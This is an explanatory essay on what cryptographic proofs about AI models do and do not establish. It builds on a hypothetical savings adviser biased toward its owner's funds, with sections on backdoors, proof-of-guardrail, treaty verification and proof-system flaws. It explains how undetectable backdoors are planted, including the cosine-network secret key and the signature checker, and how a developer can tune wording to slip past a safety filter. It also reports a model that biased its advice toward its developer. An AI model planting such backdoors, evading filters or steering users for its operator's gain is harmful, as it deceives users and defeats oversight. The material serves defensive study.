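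Zero-knowledge proofs do not have this weakness, because owning the machine does not help anyone prove a false statement. A provider could attest every reply and let an auditor demand zero-knowledge proofs for a random sample. Someone with a stolen chip key could not fake those proofs. They would test whether the committed model produced the sampled replies, but not whether the server also kept a copy of the prompts, because proving that a machine did one computation does not rule out that it did another. The public would still have to rely on the hardware, and on whoever guards it, for assurance that no copy was kept.

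## What a valid proof leaves unproved

A hypothetical company, Harrow, runs an AI savings adviser and owns several investment funds with high fees. Its model steers customers towards those funds. Harrow publishes three valid proofs. They show that each reply came from the committed model, that the model resulted from the declared training procedure on a committed dataset, and that it scored 96 per cent on a test of financial knowledge. A customer could check all three and still lose money by following the advice.

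A much milder bias of this kind has turned up in a real model. According to Qureshi's summary of an interview with the AI safety researcher Owain Evans, Anthropic's Claude gave lower estimates of the chance that the AI investment bubble would burst when users mentioned that they might invest in Anthropic, but not when they mentioned Google or OpenAI. The result does not show that anyone at Anthropic intended the bias. A valid proof that Claude produced each estimate would not have revealed it.

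### What Harrow's customers still do not know

The proof of identity rules out Harrow secretly substituting another model. But the model Harrow openly committed to is the biased one, and committing to a model doesn't require it to be unbiased.

The proof of training might establish that every document in the dataset was licensed. But Harrow can license thousands of articles that praise its funds, or write them itself. The proof keeps the data secret, so the public can't read the articles. Harrow could let an auditor screen them, but *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

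The test score is accurate, but the test measured knowledge, not favouritism. A test of favouritism could miss the bias too, even if the auditor chose the questions after Harrow had committed to the model. Suppose the model pushes Harrow's funds only when a customer mentions an inheritance, which happens in one conversation in 10,000. A test with 1,000 randomly chosen conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of including one. If the service handles a million conversations a day, about 100 customers will get the bad advice daily.

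Harrow may also have a second model it has told nobody about. A proof of inference covers only the reply it comes with. The second model could be choosing which customers get a sales call, or answering questions in a different app, and every published proof would still be valid.

Harrow could close some of these gaps by proving more, such as its score on a test that compares its own funds with similar ones. But nobody will ask for that test until someone suspects favouritism.

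### Proof that a safety filter ran

Harrow might also promise that a safety filter checks every reply. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prove such a promise for AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks. The method relies on a TEE.

1. The TEE loads and measures an open-source program that contains the filter.
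2. The developer loads its private agent into the TEE. The measurement does not cover the agent, but all the agent's inputs and outputs have to go through the open-source program.
3. For each reply, the TEE signs a report with the program's measurement and a hash of the prompt and the reply.
4. The user checks the report against the published code.

Jin and colleagues tried this on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The check caught all 10 attempts to change the filter's code, all 100 to alter a report and all 100 to alter a reply. The filters and the agent took 25 to 38 per cent longer than outside the TEE. (The paper gives an average of 34 per cent, although its four measurements average 30.) A report took about 100 milliseconds to produce and 5 milliseconds to check. The server cost 19 cents an hour instead of one cent, mainly because the TEE needed a machine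 with more memory.

The filters were much less reliable than the proof. Llama Guard 3, a model that looks for harmful content, caught 54 per cent of the unsafe examples, and 41 per cent of the examples it flagged were safe. A proof that Llama Guard 3 ran would be just as valid when the model missed unsafe content.

For this reason, Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise proof-of-guardrail as proof of safety. A dishonest developer can download the open-source filter and test wording on it until some gets through. In one of their examples, which is close to Harrow's case, an agent that reports financial news could show a valid proof and still mislead users with false advice. If the private agent can run its own commands inside the TEE, it might also bypass the filter.

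In the experiments, the agent's model and Llama Guard both ran on outside services, so the TEE's report showed only that the program was set up to call them. Users had to trust the services to run the right models. Most users also can't judge a filter from its code, so Jin and colleagues expect them to rely on researchers and shared benchmarks to identify good filters.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

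A better test might reveal Harrow's bias. But *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a trainer can hide some behaviour from every test that a computer could finish in a feasible time.

A backdoor is a secret way to change a model's answer by slightly altering the input. In the paper's main example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company then sells applicants a small change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantees approval. The model is accurate on ordinary applications, so the bank's tests find nothing wrong. A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can tell a model that contains it from an honestly trained one.

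One method works on any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a signature checker to the model. The checker treats one part of each application as a message and another part as a possible signature, and it overrides the model's decision if the signature is valid. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find an application on which the altered model and the original disagree. This assumes only that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse) exist. Someone who reads the weights may still notice the signature checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide.

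Another method survives full access to the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple network that begins with lists of random numbers, g₁, g₂ and so on. The network multiplies the input x by each list, adds an offset and takes a cosine. Its decision depends on whether this sum is positive or negative:

w₁ · cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + w₂ · cos(2π(g₂·x + b₂)) + …

Training sets only the weights w. A dishonest trainer first picks a secret key s, then draws the lists so that each g·s is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding s to the input therefore shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses the sign of every term in the sum and so reverses the decision. For example, if g·x + b is 0.1, the cosine is 0.81. If g·s is 2.5, adding s to the input makes the total 2.6 and the cosine −0.81.

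The lists look like ordinary random numbers to anyone without the key. Telling the difference would require solving lattice problems (lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are infeasible even for quantum computers. The paper has a similar method for networks with a single layer of ReLUs, which assumes that another well-studied problem, planted clique, is hard.

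These networks have only one hidden layer. Anyone who sees an application before and after the change can get the cosine backdoor's key by subtracting one version from the other. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that an outsider can efficiently find even stronger manipulations of the cosine network without the key.

Bogdanov and colleagues found a backdoor for some networks with many layers. The first layer must be a fixed table of random numbers that compresses the input, and the later layers must not greatly stretch or shrink the differences between inputs. The trainer changes only how it draws those numbers, and can then alter any input substantially and get almost the same output. This could make a dangerous item register as a harmless one. Finding such a pair of inputs without the trainer's secret is infeasible under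 standard assumptions.

| Backdoor | Models it works on | Is it hidden from someone with all the weights? | What the hiding assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature checker (2022) | Any classifier | Not by design | One-way functions exist |
| Cosine network (2022) | One hidden layer | Yes | Lattice problems are hard |
| ReLU network (2022) | One hidden layer | Yes | Planted clique is hard |
| Random first layer (2026) | Many layers, with restrictions | Yes, apart from a small statistical difference | Nothing about the inspector's computing power |

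None of these methods that survive inspection applies to a large language model like Harrow's. Bogdanov and colleagues mention a construction that covers some language models, but they consider it far from practical, and even its honest models must contain deliberately scrambled code. So the theory does not show that Harrow could hide a backdoor in its adviser this way. But it rules out a universal test for backdoors, because any efficient test that passes the honest networks in these families will almost always pass the backdoored ones too.

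### Whether a proof of honest training would help

The trainer of the cosine network can exactly follow the declared procedure on the declared data and cheat only when drawing the random numbers. If a proof of training accepts whatever random numbers the trainer supplies, it will be valid even though the model has a backdoor.

The statement therefore has to cover the source of the randomness. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested three ways to do this. The verifier can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that it drew them correctly, or several servers can generate them together, which is safe if at least one server is honest. Suppose Harrow commits to the number 7381, and a public lottery then draws 2946. The sum is 10327, and its last four digits, 0327, become the seed. A published program turns the seed into all the random numbers that training needs. Harrow cannot steer the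 result because it committed before the draw. A real seed would be much longer, so that Harrow could not try every possibility in advance.

With certified randomness, a proof of training would rule out the cosine and ReLU backdoors, the one by Bogdanov and colleagues, and also a signature checker, unless the declared procedure included one. But Harrow still chooses the data, the architecture and the procedure, which Goldwasser and colleagues considered the more serious problem. Harrow's customers specify none of these, so a proof of training serves them less well than it would a client who specifies everything and only needs someone else's computers.

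Outsiders can learn to detect some backdoors that come from the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers a trainer who changes only the labels, which are the answers attached to the training examples. The trainer gives one answer to examples that contain a secret trigger and normal answers to the rest. If training on 5,000 such examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, anyone else with 5,000 similar examples can run the same training to get a detector for it. The trainer therefore cannot use this method to teach the model a trigger that is too hard for outsiders to learn.

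Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret was easy enough for the attacker to install, a defender with the same number of examples could reconstruct it. When it was as hard to learn as a cryptographic key, neither did better than chance.

This is of limited help to Harrow's customers. A defender needs many inputs that set off the backdoor, and usually gets them only from deliberate attacks on the model or after something has gone wrong. Kaneko's result also assumes that the defender has the model's weights, which Harrow keeps secret. It does not cover training examples whose inputs the trainer designed around a secret key, so such data might still hide a backdoor that a proof of honest training would not rule out.

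### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) covers ways to remove backdoors from a model without first checking whether it has any. People wash their hands without checking for germs for the same reason: washing removes any that are there and does no harm otherwise. The paper builds on methods from the 1980s for getting correct answers from faulty programs.

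Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers, keeping only the last two digits, but somebody has rigged it to give the wrong answer to 27 + 58. The user can avoid asking that question by picking a random number, such as 41, and asking for 27 + 41 and 58 − 41 instead. The answers are 68 and 17. The user then asks for 68 + 17 and gets 85, which is correct. If the program is wrong on a random 15 per cent of questions, all three answers will be right about 61 per cent of the time. The user can repeat the process with other random numbers and take the most common result.

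A similar trick works on a model if the correct answers lie close to a straight line. To get an answer for an input of 90, the user might ask about 50 and 70. If the model returns 20 and 24, the line through these points gives 28 at 90. The user repeats this with other random points and takes the median of the results. A backdoor at 90 has no effect, because the user never asks the model about 90.

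Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such methods remove backdoors if the correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, or belong to a class that includes shallow decision trees. The user can check the model's average accuracy with a random sample, but must assume that the correct answers have this form. Small errors can also grow a lot when the input contains many numbers. The paper describes its results as preliminary evidence that such methods could eventually work on real systems.

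Nobody has a polynomial formula for good financial advice, so these methods would not work on Harrow's adviser. They also require the model to be right on most inputs. If Harrow's model recommended Harrow's own funds to nearly everybody, its answers to different questions would show the same bias.

### Connecting a test to the model in use

Many of these objections concern things a proof was never meant to show. A proof of inference cannot show that a model gives fair advice, but it can make other people's evidence about the model much more useful.

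Suppose an independent evaluator asks Harrow's model to compare two funds, then swaps the funds' names and asks again. After 1,000 such pairs, it finds that the model usually prefers whichever fund has Harrow's name. Harrow could reply that this was an old version and that customers now use a better one. If the evaluator had found no bias, customers would worry that Harrow had given it a less biased model than the one they use. A chain of evidence can settle both questions.

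1. **Commitment.** Harrow publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
2. **Access.** The evaluator confirms that it is testing those weights. It can calculate the commitment itself if Harrow gives it the weights. Otherwise, it can demand a proof of inference for each reply in the test.
3. **Report.** The evaluator signs and publishes a report that contains the commitment, the tests and the results. It also records the hidden instructions and filters that were in place.
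4. **Deployment.** Harrow proves that the replies its customers receive come from the same weights. To save computing, it would probably prove only a random sample.
5. **Surroundings.** An attestation report shows that the customers' version has the same hidden instructions and filters.
6. **Comparison.** The customer's software, or an auditor, checks that the commitment in the proofs matches the one in the evaluator's report.

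If every link holds, the evaluator's findings apply to the model that customers are using. When Harrow updates the weights, the commitment changes, so everyone can see that the old report does not cover the new model. Regular checks against the original model's commitment would probably also have helped Prime Intellect discover the intruder's edited copy much sooner.

A customer who lost money could also use the proof to show a court that Harrow's committed model wrote the advice, so Harrow could not plausibly claim that the customer had made it up. If an evaluator had already found the bias in that model, the customer would have a much stronger case.

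The chain's value depends on the quality of the evaluation. If the evaluator never thinks of swapping the funds' names, its clean report will mislead readers even though it applies to the right model. Customers also have to trust the evaluator's honesty, because a signature shows who wrote a report, not whether the evaluator ran the tests.

Schnabl and colleagues' Attestable Audits makes most of these connections inside TEEs. Jin and colleagues call it the closest work to their own, but argue that their proof-of-guardrail is more flexible because developers can adopt a well-tested filter without repeating a full audit. This helps a developer that updates its agent every week, but users learn only which filter ran, not how the agent behaves.

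### What treaty designers would add

Governments that agree to limit AI development would face the same problem as Harrow's customers, with higher stakes. Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines more broadly how rival states could check each other's compliance. This working paper from the research organisation RAND and other institutions draws on 18 interviews with experts. One of its examples is a rule that, before releasing a model widely, developers must test how much it would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction.

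Baker and colleagues divide the task in two. Inspectors have to check the computing that a state declares, confirming that models and their outputs were produced as claimed and that the models have the required properties. They also have to make sure that there is no large undeclared computing in known or hidden data centres. The chain from evaluation to deployment helps only with declared computing. Finding a second, secret model requires evidence about what all the chips were doing.

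The proposal has six layers of verification:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, a data centre's use of electricity
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

Suppose the sensors indicate that 10,000 chips were busy for a month, but the declared work would have needed only 7,000. Inspectors would ask what the other 3,000 were doing. This check would not reveal every secret model, because the proposal covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and Harrow could run a small second model on far fewer.

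Baker and colleagues intend each of the six layers, once complete, to verify compliance by itself, so a state would have to defeat all six to cheat safely. Much of the technology does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested against attack. They expect states could get around the chip features, network devices and sensors until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

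Inspection on this scale could leak trade secrets, slow innovation and give the inspectors too much power. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting inspection to the largest projects and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

Verifying that developers followed a technical rule does not show that the rule achieves its purpose. Inspectors for an AI treaty might confirm that every model scored below the agreed limit on a weapons test, but the treaty would still fail if its negotiators had set the limit too high or chosen a test that missed the danger.

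## How a proof system itself can fail

Harrow's proofs were valid, but they gave little evidence of whether its advice was good. A proof system itself can also fail, so that the verifier accepts a false statement. To prevent this, five layers must all work correctly.

1. Hardness assumptions: nobody can feasibly solve certain mathematical problems, such as finding two files with the same hash.
2. Protocol: if those problems are hard, the messages between prover and verifier expose any false statement.
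3. Circuit: the formal description of the computation includes every rule that the real computation follows.
4. Code: the programs carry out the protocol as its designers wrote it.
5. The user's verifier: the program on the user's machine is the one that experts examined.

A cheat needs a flaw in only one of the five.

### Problems that may be easier than they look

Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December that researchers at each company had found flaws in part of the internet's cryptography during tests of unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics, so a software patch won't fix them and users will have to switch to other algorithms. The companies did not name the affected algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. They said that the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards, which are algorithms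 that the US standards agency NIST chose to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), three US federal bodies said on 2 December that the findings posed no immediate and widespread threat, but one of them, the National Security Agency, described "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information in a separate notice. Both statements could be true if the danger is serious but some way off.

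No published finding breaks the hardness assumptions behind the proof systems described here, but the unpublished ones might. Groth16, KZG and Kimchi all depend on elliptic curves, as do the signatures on attestation reports from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. The Rupture Brief notes that the companies did not say whether elliptic curves are affected. They are an obvious candidate because the post-quantum standards are meant to replace them, but that is a guess. If it is right, someone could forge such proofs without a quantum computer.

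FlashProve depends on a hash function instead. One of NIST's post-quantum standards is a signature method that relies only on hash functions, so the companies' assurance about the standards is slightly reassuring for FlashProve. The evidence is only indirect, because FlashProve uses BLAKE2, which is not one of the hash functions in that standard.

On 30 November, Anthropic had also published results about lattices that an AI had found. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) explains that the new quantum attack applies only to certain structured lattices, would take astronomical resources against today's systems, and does not help an attacker with an ordinary computer. None of the proof systems described here relies on lattices.

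Goldwasser, who co-founded the encryption company Duality Technologies, wants companies to be careful about how they disclose such discoveries. But she opposes slowing the research, because nobody can confine mathematics to one country or a few laboratories. Her argument is especially strong for proof systems, because an attacker who alone knows of a weakness can forge proofs for years without anyone noticing, while users who hear of it can switch to another system. Between disclosure and the switch, however, more people can forge proofs, and many verifiers still accept them.

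### A conjecture that halved the work

Hash-based systems also rely on the mathematics of the error-correcting code that stretches the prover's table into a longer list. In a Reed–Solomon code, the usual choice, an honest list contains the values of one low-degree polynomial at many points. A cheating prover may commit to a list that only partly matches such a polynomial. If the list differs from every honest list in a fraction δ of its entries, each random check by the verifier has a 1 − δ chance of missing the problem.

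The verifier tests random combinations of several lists, so the designers need to know that combining bad lists rarely produces a good one. This property is called a proximity gap. FRI, the most widely used test of this kind, depends on a theorem proving that property, according to *Optimal Proximity Gap for Folded Reed–Solomon Codes via Subspace Designs* (2026).

The maximum δ depends on the rate R, which is the length of the original table divided by the length of the stretched list. *Optimal Proximity Gaps for Subspace-Design Codes and (Random) Reed-Solomon Codes* (Goyal and Guruswami, 2025) describes proofs for δ up to 1 − √R, the Johnson radius. Many system designers assumed that the same held almost up to 1 − R. With R = 1/4, the two limits are 1/2 and 3/4, so a bad list goes undetected in each look with a probability of 1/2 under the proven limit and 1/4 under the conjectured one.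 To reduce a forger's chance to one in 2¹²⁸, the verifier needs 128 looks under the proven limit and 64 under the conjectured one. The conjectured limit halves the number of looks for any R, because (√R)² = R, and this makes proofs roughly half as long.

In 2025, the conjecture turned out to be false. zkSecurity's *Proximity Gaps* lists three papers that disprove it. One, *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025), refutes versions that support FRI and three related protocols. Another is *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes* (Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues, 2025), four of whose five authors had helped to propose the main conjecture.

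Nobody has forged a proof this way. The refutations concern values of δ close to 1 − R, and a slightly weaker conjecture may still be true. But if a system checks 64 entries and is advertised as limiting a forger's chance to one in 2¹²⁸, the limit that can now be proven by the simple count above is only about one in 2⁶⁴, and a well-funded organisation could make 2⁶⁴ attempts. Checking more entries fixes this but makes proofs longer. Rosa Del Mar (2026), a news digest, reported in March that the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, was moving to the proven limit.

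### Protocols that experts had reviewed

Zcash is a cryptocurrency that lets people hide the amounts they pay. Each hidden payment comes with a zero-knowledge proof that the payer is not creating money. In March 2018, Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company that developed Zcash, found that an attacker could forge these proofs and counterfeit coins without limit.

The flaw was in a protocol that four leading researchers had published in 2014. One of them, Alessandro Chiesa, later worked on FlashProve. The protocol's trusted setup published extra numbers that honest provers never used, but a cheating prover could use them to turn a proof of one statement into a valid-looking proof of another. This worked even if the participants in the setup had destroyed their secrets. Experts had studied the protocol for years without noticing the flaw. The company told very few people, switched to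 Groth16 in October 2018, and disclosed the flaw in February 2019.

The Fiat–Shamir transform has a different weakness. It replaces the verifier's random challenges with hashes, which are not truly random. Cryptographers already knew that this makes some protocols insecure, but all the known examples were artificial. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) showed in *How to Prove False Statements* that it also affects a standard system based on GKR. Whatever hash function the system uses, they can design a program for which the verifier accepts a false result.

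In general terms, the program being proved contains the hash function, so it can compute the challenges itself, which no program could do if they were truly random. The program's designer can therefore make a false claim look right at exactly the points the verifier will test. Freivalds' check has the same weakness when the prover knows the random column in advance.

The cheater has to choose the program, or at least rewrite it. Khovratovich and colleagues showed that any program can be rewritten to contain the trap without changing what it does. Testing the program would therefore not reveal the trap, although reading the code might. One remedy is to use a hash function that takes more sequential steps than any program the system accepts. Another is to let only trusted people write the program.

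An AI provider that proves computations on a standard, published architecture chooses the weights but not the program, so it has much less room to cheat. In principle, it could look for weights that make the network itself calculate the hash, but the network would have to do this within a fixed number of layers and still give customers sensible replies. Khovratovich and colleagues did not attempt this.

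Cryptographers disagree about how much to worry. Schneier on Security's *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol* says the affected programs are still "highly contrived" and expects no practical attacks. Cryptography Engineering's *how to prove false statements part 2* (2025) takes the result as a warning that idealised hash functions can make people confident in schemes that are completely insecure. Designers still rely on idealised hash functions. For example, the security theorem for *Sable* (2026), a proof system for language models from November, assumes that the hash function BLAKE3 is perfectly random.

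### Missing constraints

A circuit is a long list of equations, called constraints, that the prover's secret numbers have to satisfy. If a constraint is missing, the prover can choose false numbers and still produce a valid proof.

The rescaling step in the integer model divides by 16 and drops the remainder. For the number 290, the quotient is 18 and the remainder is 2. The circuit checks that 290 = 16q + r and that r is between 0 and 15. Without the second check, q = 5 and r = 210 would also pass, as would any other whole number q with a suitable r. The prover could then manipulate the model's scores, and therefore its reply. Ordinary testing would not reveal the missing check, because an honest prover's numbers pass either way.

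In 2024, Chaliasos and colleagues published a survey of 141 vulnerabilities in SNARK systems. Missing constraints accounted for the great majority of the circuit-level vulnerabilities.

Developers also have a reason to remove constraints, because more constraints make proving slower. *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies ezkl and zkml, two programs that turn neural networks into circuits. Both build circuits from standard parts. Each part includes all the checks it would need by itself, so some checks repeat what others already guarantee.

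Deciding which constraints to remove is hard because one may be redundant only while another is in place. Suppose a circuit requires x + y = 10, x between 0 and 10, and y between 0 and 10. Given the equation, either range check implies the other, so a developer can safely remove one. But if the developer removes both, the circuit will accept x = 15 and y = −5.

Xue and colleagues built a tool that removes constraints from a circuit, recording which constraints justify each removal and rejecting circular justifications. On circuits with up to 25.3 million constraints, it removed an average of 25.5 per cent of the constraints and cut proving time by 33.4 per cent. The smaller circuit accepts nothing that the original would have rejected, but if the original lacked a necessary constraint, the smaller one lacks it too.

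Some systems deliberately omit checks. *Sable* does not prove that the committed weights are within their permitted range, so whoever computes the commitment has to check this. Anyone can do both if the model's weights are public. *Sable* would also be a poor choice for a secret model, because each proof reveals a little more of the encoded weights, and about 19,000 proofs are enough to reconstruct them all.

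### Mistakes in the code

A sound protocol and a complete circuit still need correct software. In 2022, Trail of Bits, a security company, disclosed that several proof systems had implemented the Fiat–Shamir transform insecurely, which let malicious users forge proofs. Typically, the programmers had left part of the statement out of the hash, so a cheat could learn the challenges first and then choose the missing part to suit them. *Weak Fiat-Shamir Attacks on Modern Proof Systems* (Dao, Grubbs and colleagues, 2024) reports 36 implementations with this kind of mistake, across 12 proof systems. The fix is simply to hash the whole statement, but honest proofs work without it, so nothing prompts the programmers to look for the mistake.

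Many systems share the same libraries, so a mistake in one library can affect every system that uses it. Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) warn in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* that one wrong multiplication or folding step in the Plonky3 library would silently invalidate every proof from the virtual machines that use it.

### The verifier on the user's machine

Most customers would use an app or a website to verify proofs rather than compile a verifier themselves. If Harrow supplied it, Harrow could make it show a green tick even for an invalid proof. An independent verifier with public source code and a reproducible build removes most of this risk, but independent experts and the public still rely on a compiler.

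Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained the problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He described a compiler with two hidden features. When it compiles the program that checks passwords, it makes that program accept a secret password of Thompson's. When it compiles a new version of itself, it adds both hidden features to that version. Thompson could then delete both features from the compiler's source code. People reading the source would find nothing wrong, but compiling it with the existing compiler would produce another rigged one. He concluded that people cannot fully trust code they did not write entirely themselves.

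A rigged compiler could do the same to a verifier by making it accept any proof that contains a certain mark. David A. Wheeler later developed a defence in which the user compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated second compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the final file is identical to the suspect compiler, a backdoor could have survived only if the second compiler was rigged in the same way.

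Another defence is to check the compiled code directly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such a proof holds even if the compiler is faulty. People still have to trust the processor and the program that checks the proof. However, unrelated organisations can supply these, and a cheat would have to corrupt the ones a particular user relies on.

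### Machine-checked security proofs

The Zcash flaw persisted because people had to find it by reading. In formal verification, somebody writes the theorem and every step of its proof in a precise language, and a small program called a kernel checks that each step follows. Lean and Isabelle are two widely used tools for this.

FlashProve's team proved in Lean that its protocol has completeness, soundness and zero knowledge. A Lean proof has to list its assumptions, so a specialist can see whether the theorem depends on a doubtful conjecture. Pogorelec describes two verifiers. The first is written in Lean, which confirms that the verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. It is slow, so most users would run the second, which is written in C++. The two agreed on every test proof. That is good evidence against accidental errors, but a forger would look for an unusual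 proof that nobody had tested. In a serious dispute, a court could have an expert run the Lean verifier as well.

The prover is not formally verified. A bug in it could make honest proofs fail or leak the weights, but it could not make a sound verifier accept a false statement.

Anthropic also warns that it does not guarantee that the three versions of FlashProve (the paper, the protocol in Lean and the running code) match. Someone has to compare the Lean statements with the paper.

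Dalal's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* shows how difficult that comparison can be. Dalal, who also worked on FlashProve, had Claude formalise about 30 pages of arguments for another proof system. This took people one to two times as long as writing the original paper, whereas formalisation usually takes ten times as long. It also exposed an error in the paper, which claimed that one protocol hid its secrets perfectly when it hid them only almost perfectly.

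Claude's proofs were reliable because Lean checked them, but its definitions contained mistakes that Lean could not detect. Claude sometimes swapped the order of "for every" and "there is", which can turn "for every lock there is a key that opens it" into "there is a key that opens every lock". It also defined cheating provers that did not retain all the information from earlier in the exchange. A theorem about such provers can be true and still give no protection against real ones. Dalal recommends that people write the definitions by hand and leave only the proofs to the model.

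Other projects have given AI more of the work. Math Inc.'s *Certifying the FRI protocol* presents a Lean proof of FRI's soundness. The company's AI system, Gauss, wrote both the statements and the proofs. Klaus and colleagues translated parts of working proof-system code into Lean, where an AI prover completed two missing theorems. People still had to decide what the code was supposed to do. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that this is now the bottleneck, because proofs have become easy to produce.

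"Formally verified" can therefore mean several things:

- *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) covers only the version with a live verifier, which leaves out the Fiat–Shamir transform. Anyone applying its results to the running verifier would also have to trust a software library, the compiler and the operating system.
- *Isabelle/STARK* (2026) includes the transform, but with an ideal hash function.
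- The Ethereum Foundation examined a claim that the instructions of SP1, a virtual machine that proves its own execution, had been verified as correct. It found that the work covered soundness for certain instructions, and that it assumed, among other things, that Lean's kernel is correct.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about formal verification but is little reassured to hear that a system is formally verified, because such systems can still have bugs. A user would learn more from the exact theorem and its list of assumptions, although few users could understand either.

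AI is making proof systems easier both to attack and to defend, but the balance differs between layers. A machine-checked proof can permanently rule out an error in a protocol, a circuit or a program, but no one has proved that the mathematical problems underlying these systems are hard. Cryptographers believe they are hard mainly because many people have tried and failed to solve them, and researchers have only recently begun trying with AI models.

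### What a failure would look like

A forged proof that exploits a flaw in a verifier will pass every verifier with the same flaw, however many people check it. More checking also wouldn't catch an attestation report signed with a stolen chip key, or a proof forged using the flaw that researchers found in a Swiss voting system in 2019.

When the Zcash company looked for counterfeiting, it could not pick out false payments, because their proofs looked the same as valid ones and the amounts were secret. It could see only the totals going into and out of the pool of hidden coins. If more had come out than gone in, somebody must have counterfeited coins. The company found no sign of this, and thought few people had the skill to discover the flaw. But counterfeit coins that nobody had withdrawn would not have shown up in the totals.

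Proofs of inference have no such running total, so a forged proof would be discovered only through other evidence. For example, an auditor with the weights might repeat the calculation and get a different reply, a statistical test might detect a substitute model, or an employee might speak out. An auditor could also ask for proofs of some replies from a second, unrelated system, since a forger would then need a flaw in both.

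Once a flaw becomes public, every earlier proof from that system is in doubt. A provider that kept its weights and records can use a repaired system to prove a sample of its old replies again, as long as the commitments it published at the time are still secure. If the provider has deleted its weights and records, nobody will be able to tell from the proofs alone which old replies were genuine.

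## Whether people can be justified in trusting a proof they do not understand

A customer asks Harrow's savings adviser a question, and a green tick appears beside the reply. The tick is supposed to mean that a program on her phone has checked a proof of inference. She knows no cryptography, but she takes the tick as evidence that the reply came from the model Harrow committed to.

1. The verifier program accepted the proof.
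2. The verifier accepts only true statements.
3. The statement means what she takes it to mean.
4. So the claim is true.

The conclusion follows from the three premises, so any doubt must be about them. Suppose she is 99 per cent sure of the first, 95 per cent sure of the second and 70 per cent sure of the third. If her doubts are independent, the proof gives her about 66 per cent assurance (0.99 × 0.95 × 0.70). A good protocol may limit a forger's chance of success to one in 2¹²⁸, but that figure concerns only a small part of the second premise and barely affects the total.

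### Whether the verifier accepted

Her evidence for the first premise is a picture on a screen. Philosophers have argued about evidence from computers since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used one to prove that four colours are enough to give neighbouring regions on any flat map different colours. Their program checked 1,936 arrangements of regions to prove this result, known as the four-colour theorem (Paulson, *When is a computer proof a proof?*, 2023).

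The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that nobody could survey this proof, that is, go through every step in a lifetime. Mathematicians had to rely on the computer, and their confidence in it rested on facts about its hardware and software. Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, explain that Tymoczko therefore saw the computer run as an experiment. On his view, people know the theorem partly from experience, and mathematics is open to the same kind of error as natural science.

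Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of a proof. An expert's long proof is still a proof in the ordinary sense even if a student cannot follow it. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied that calculation by hand is empirical too, because anyone who relies on it needs evidence that somebody calculated correctly. The four-colour proof supports them, since people had to inspect about 10,000 cases by hand. Paulson notes that Appel's 13-year-old daughter did much of this work. Critics worried about the program but apparently not about the hand checking. Appel recalled that at an early lecture, listeners over 40 could not believe a computer's proof, while younger ones could not believe 700 pages of hand calculation.

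Harrow's customer wants to know what a company did on its computers. Nobody could work that out by reasoning alone, so it hardly matters to her whether running a verifier counts as an experiment. But her check could go wrong, as experiments do. Malicious software may have tampered with her phone, or the app may display a tick without checking anything. Appel's answer to such worries was that any doubter could write a short program and repeat the calculation on another computer. A publicly checkable proof makes such replication easy, because the customer can give the same file to a verifier from an unrelated organisation, on a different device. If both verifiers accept it, she has good grounds for the first premise without knowing any mathematics.

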